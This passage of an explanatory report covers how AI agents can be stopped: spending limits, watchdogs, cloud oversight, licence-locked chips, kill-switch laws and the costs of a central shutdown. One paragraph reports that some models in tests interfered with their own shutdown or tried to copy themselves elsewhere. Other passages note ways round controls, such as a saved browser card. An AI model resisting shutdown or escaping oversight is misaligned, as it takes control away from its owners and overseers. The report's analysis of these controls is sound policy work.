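| Split agent | Host, card company, supplier | Host suspends the account; the agent stalls at its next call | Agent software, scripts and any backup model | Card company blocks the card; owner ends the process at 7 a.m. |
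| Open model from a hosting company | Host, card company, supplier | Host refuses the calls; the agent stalls at its next call | The whole agent, if another host takes over | Card company blocks the card; owner ends the process at 7 a.m. |
| On-site closed model | Customer's staff, card company, supplier | Staff end the process, within minutes if on duty | Deliveries already ordered, and scripts on other machines | Staff freeze the card and credentials |
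| Self-run agent | Card company, supplier | Card company blocks the card, after several charges | The agent, with any other card or account it can use | Owner ends the process at 7 a.m. |

### Limits that work while the owner sleeps

An owner can avoid most of this damage by setting limits in advance. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests four kinds: a hard stop with a cap on the number of steps, a spending ceiling, a pause until a person approves, and a breaker that detects repeated loops. A ceiling of €200 a night would have stopped the hotel's agent after three orders, and requiring a person to approve any repeat order would have stopped it after one.

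These limits need to be outside the agent's control. Ganglani recommends a separate "watchdog" program between the agent and all its tools, so every payment has to pass through it. This fails if the agent can reach a tool another way, for example through a browser with a saved card. A spending limit at the bank is harder to get around, and a household can set one without writing any code.

Hemingway also advises making these controls "fail closed", so the agent stops if a control breaks. That suits an agent that places kitchen orders, which can wait until morning. An agent that runs the hotel's heating in January would need a simple thermostat to take over if it stopped.

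In controlled tests, some advanced models have interfered with their own shutdown or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Researchers don't yet know whether people could reliably stop a system built to evade them.

### How far can banks and server companies reach?

Even an agent that the hotel runs itself depends on the supplier, the card company, the internet provider and, if its software runs on a rented server, the server's owner. Any of them can refuse service, often within minutes, without access to the model's weights.

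But such refusals can only target a customer, not a model. A bank can freeze the hotel's card, but it can't freeze the cards of everyone who runs a faulty version of Qwen, because it doesn't know who they are. Agent identifiers would help only if they named the model and owners used them.

Cutting off a customer can also do more harm than the agent does. If the bank freezes the hotel's whole account, the owner can't pay the staff, and if the internet provider disconnects the building, the guests lose their connection too. Neither step would stop an agent that is deleting files on the office computer, because it can do that without a bank or the internet.

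How easily an agent can be shut down depends mostly on what its owner intends. After an accident, the owner will want to stop the agent and only needs the card company to limit the damage until morning. A criminal who is cut off can open an account under another name or use a stolen card. Moving an OpenClaw agent to a new server mostly means copying a folder and reinstalling the program. A criminal who runs thousands of agents, or a model as large as Kimi K3, has more trouble moving because few companies have enough suitable machines to spare.

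### Should cloud companies check their customers?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using that dependence on large machines to regulate AI through the companies that rent them out. It argues that cloud companies should secure AI systems, keep records of who uses their machines, verify what large customers are doing and enforce rules against them. It compares this role to that of banks, which must check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments.

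Cloud companies could act as enforcers by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling an AI system that was spreading from machine to machine. This would give governments a way to stop a large agent operation run by its users on rented hardware, even though the model's developer had no control over it.

Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do much of this without reading customers' data. Billing records and basic hardware measurements can probably show whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the work has used. They can't show what data the customer trained on, and they probably couldn't show that an agent was ordering too much milk, so someone else would have to report the fault before the cloud company knew which server to turn off.

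The proposal focuses on the most advanced AI and would not affect small customers. A hotel's agent on a cheap server, for example, would be far below any likely threshold. Customers could try to avoid the checks by splitting their work among several companies or moving it abroad, so Heim and colleagues want companies to report in a standard way and governments to coordinate their rules.

At the time, the United States had begun to move in this direction. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had finished the rules, although the proposal also rested on a 2021 order.

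American policy then relied more on export controls. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 put similar pressure on companies that rent out models. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep the models running for Americans, but users would have had less privacy.

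### Licences that expire and chips with locks

A developer can build a time limit into a closed model that it installs on a customer's site. The weights are encrypted, and protected hardware can decrypt them only with a licence key that expires. If the developer refuses to renew the key, the model stops.

The length of the licence determines how useful this is. With a 30-day key, a decision to stop the model would take effect after 15 days on average. In that time, an agent ordering €60 of food every ten minutes would spend about €130,000. A one-day key would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but a customer whose connection failed for more than a day could lose access to a model that was working properly. A ship or a secure site without a network might not be able to use such a model at all.

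Expiring keys don't work for open weights, because the files don't need a key to run. A developer could add a check to the software that runs them, but an owner could remove it or use other software, so any effective check would have to be in the hardware.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would need an operating licence, as Scribner reports. A design of this kind could work in three steps:

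1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the chip.
2. A licensing body sends the chip a signed message that allows it to run until a certain date or for a certain amount of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature and stops, or slows down, when the licence runs out.

Hardware could also accept only software that an approved organisation has signed, as games consoles do. This could prevent an AI chip from loading a model that a government had banned.

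Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says manufacturers would have to strengthen them against skilled attackers. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the locks into all of them. A lock introduced in 2027 would not affect cards that people already own, so an RTX 5090 bought in 2025 could still run agents for years.

The locks would create several problems for owners. A bookkeeper who kept an old model because it wrote polite letters could lose access to it if the licensing body stopped approving it. The machine might stop working if that body closed or its servers failed, and would be worth less second-hand if the licence did not transfer. Researchers who modify models would need permission for each new version, or an exemption that others could misuse. NVIDIA argued in 2025 that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers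 and hostile governments could exploit them.

These burdens are easier to justify for chips in data centres than for those in home computers. A few thousand large buyers could manage licences with paid staff, and their machines can run the most capable models. Locking every graphics card would impose them on millions of people, many of whom use their cards only for games, to control much weaker models.

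### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar and bring it to a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed it. It will now apply to standalone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It will apply to AI built into products such as machinery from 2 August 2028, according to the Data Protection Report (2026).

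Under Article 14, the organisation that uses the system controls the stop button. The article doesn't require a developer to be able to stop an agent remotely, so a bank could comply while running its own agent for assessing loans. It wouldn't apply to the hotel's purchasing agent, which is not high-risk.

California's SB 1047 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered training, the model itself and modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. Moonshot would therefore not have needed a way to stop a copy of its model running in someone's office. Without that limit, the bill would have made it almost impossible to publish the weights of a covered model.

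SB 1047 would also have given cloud companies a duty similar to the one Heim and colleagues proposed. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to know their customers and be able to shut down any machines used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A later, much milder California bill would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not require them to have that ability, according to the Assembly's analysis of the bill's amendments.

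The federal *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend a single account and shut the system down completely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, and defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported then that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

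The bill applies only to companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million. The bill does not cover an owner who runs an agent for their own business or a developer that only publishes weights.

Some large open models could fall below the cost threshold even when a big company hosts them. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations per second, that would cost about $4 million. Moonshot's earlier experiments would add to this, but the total would reach the threshold only if they cost more than 20 times as much as the final training.

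The bill's definition of an incident is uneven. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. But "loss of control" has no minimum harm, and could include any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill also exempts structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that its sponsors cite to justify the bill.

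Microsoft's draft code of conduct instead tries to shape how the company's own models respond to a shutdown. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft should guide these models from 2027. They would have to accept shutdown, and fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model trained this way would keep the behaviour wherever it ran, but an owner with the weights could train the behaviour away. The code is also voluntary and applies only to Microsoft.

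### What a central switch can cost

A false alarm is cheap if it stops one purchasing agent overnight and expensive if it stops millions. For a single agent, stopping is worthwhile when:

Probability of a real fault × hourly damage > probability of a false alarm × hourly cost of stopping

The hotel's faulty agent wastes €360 an hour, while pausing a healthy one might cost €1 an hour, so stopping the agent is worthwhile even if there is only a 1% chance it is faulty. If a provider has 10 million agents and 1,000 of them have the fault, stopping all 10 million would prevent €360,000 of damage an hour but cost €10 million an hour. The provider should pause only the agents that show the fault, unless the fault could do far more harm than unwanted grocery orders.

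Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff must pause any of the company's own training runs or evaluations if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A company can accept unnecessary pauses in its own research more easily than its customers can accept them in their work.

A central switch is also a target. Someone who stole a provider's credentials could stop all its customers' agents and demand a ransom to restart them. A competitor could try to trigger a shutdown with false reports. Even a security company can cause a widespread outage by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which now sells an AI kill switch, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

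Governments can pressure whoever is able to shut down an agent. A source at Anthropic told Axios that, before the formal order in June, officials telephoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. A person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would be afraid to defy the White House. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and pausing access itself.

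Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the legal process to be fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Lieu also criticised the use of export controls, which offered "no graduated options". The AI Kill Switch Act would require a proportionate response, but it wouldn't make a mistaken order easy to reverse. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court.

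Customers would suffer much of the harm from a long shutdown. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. Under the bill, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital or power company would need to test that backup regularly, since an older model may handle the same instructions differently. The hotel could manage with a list of its usual orders and the supplier's phone number.
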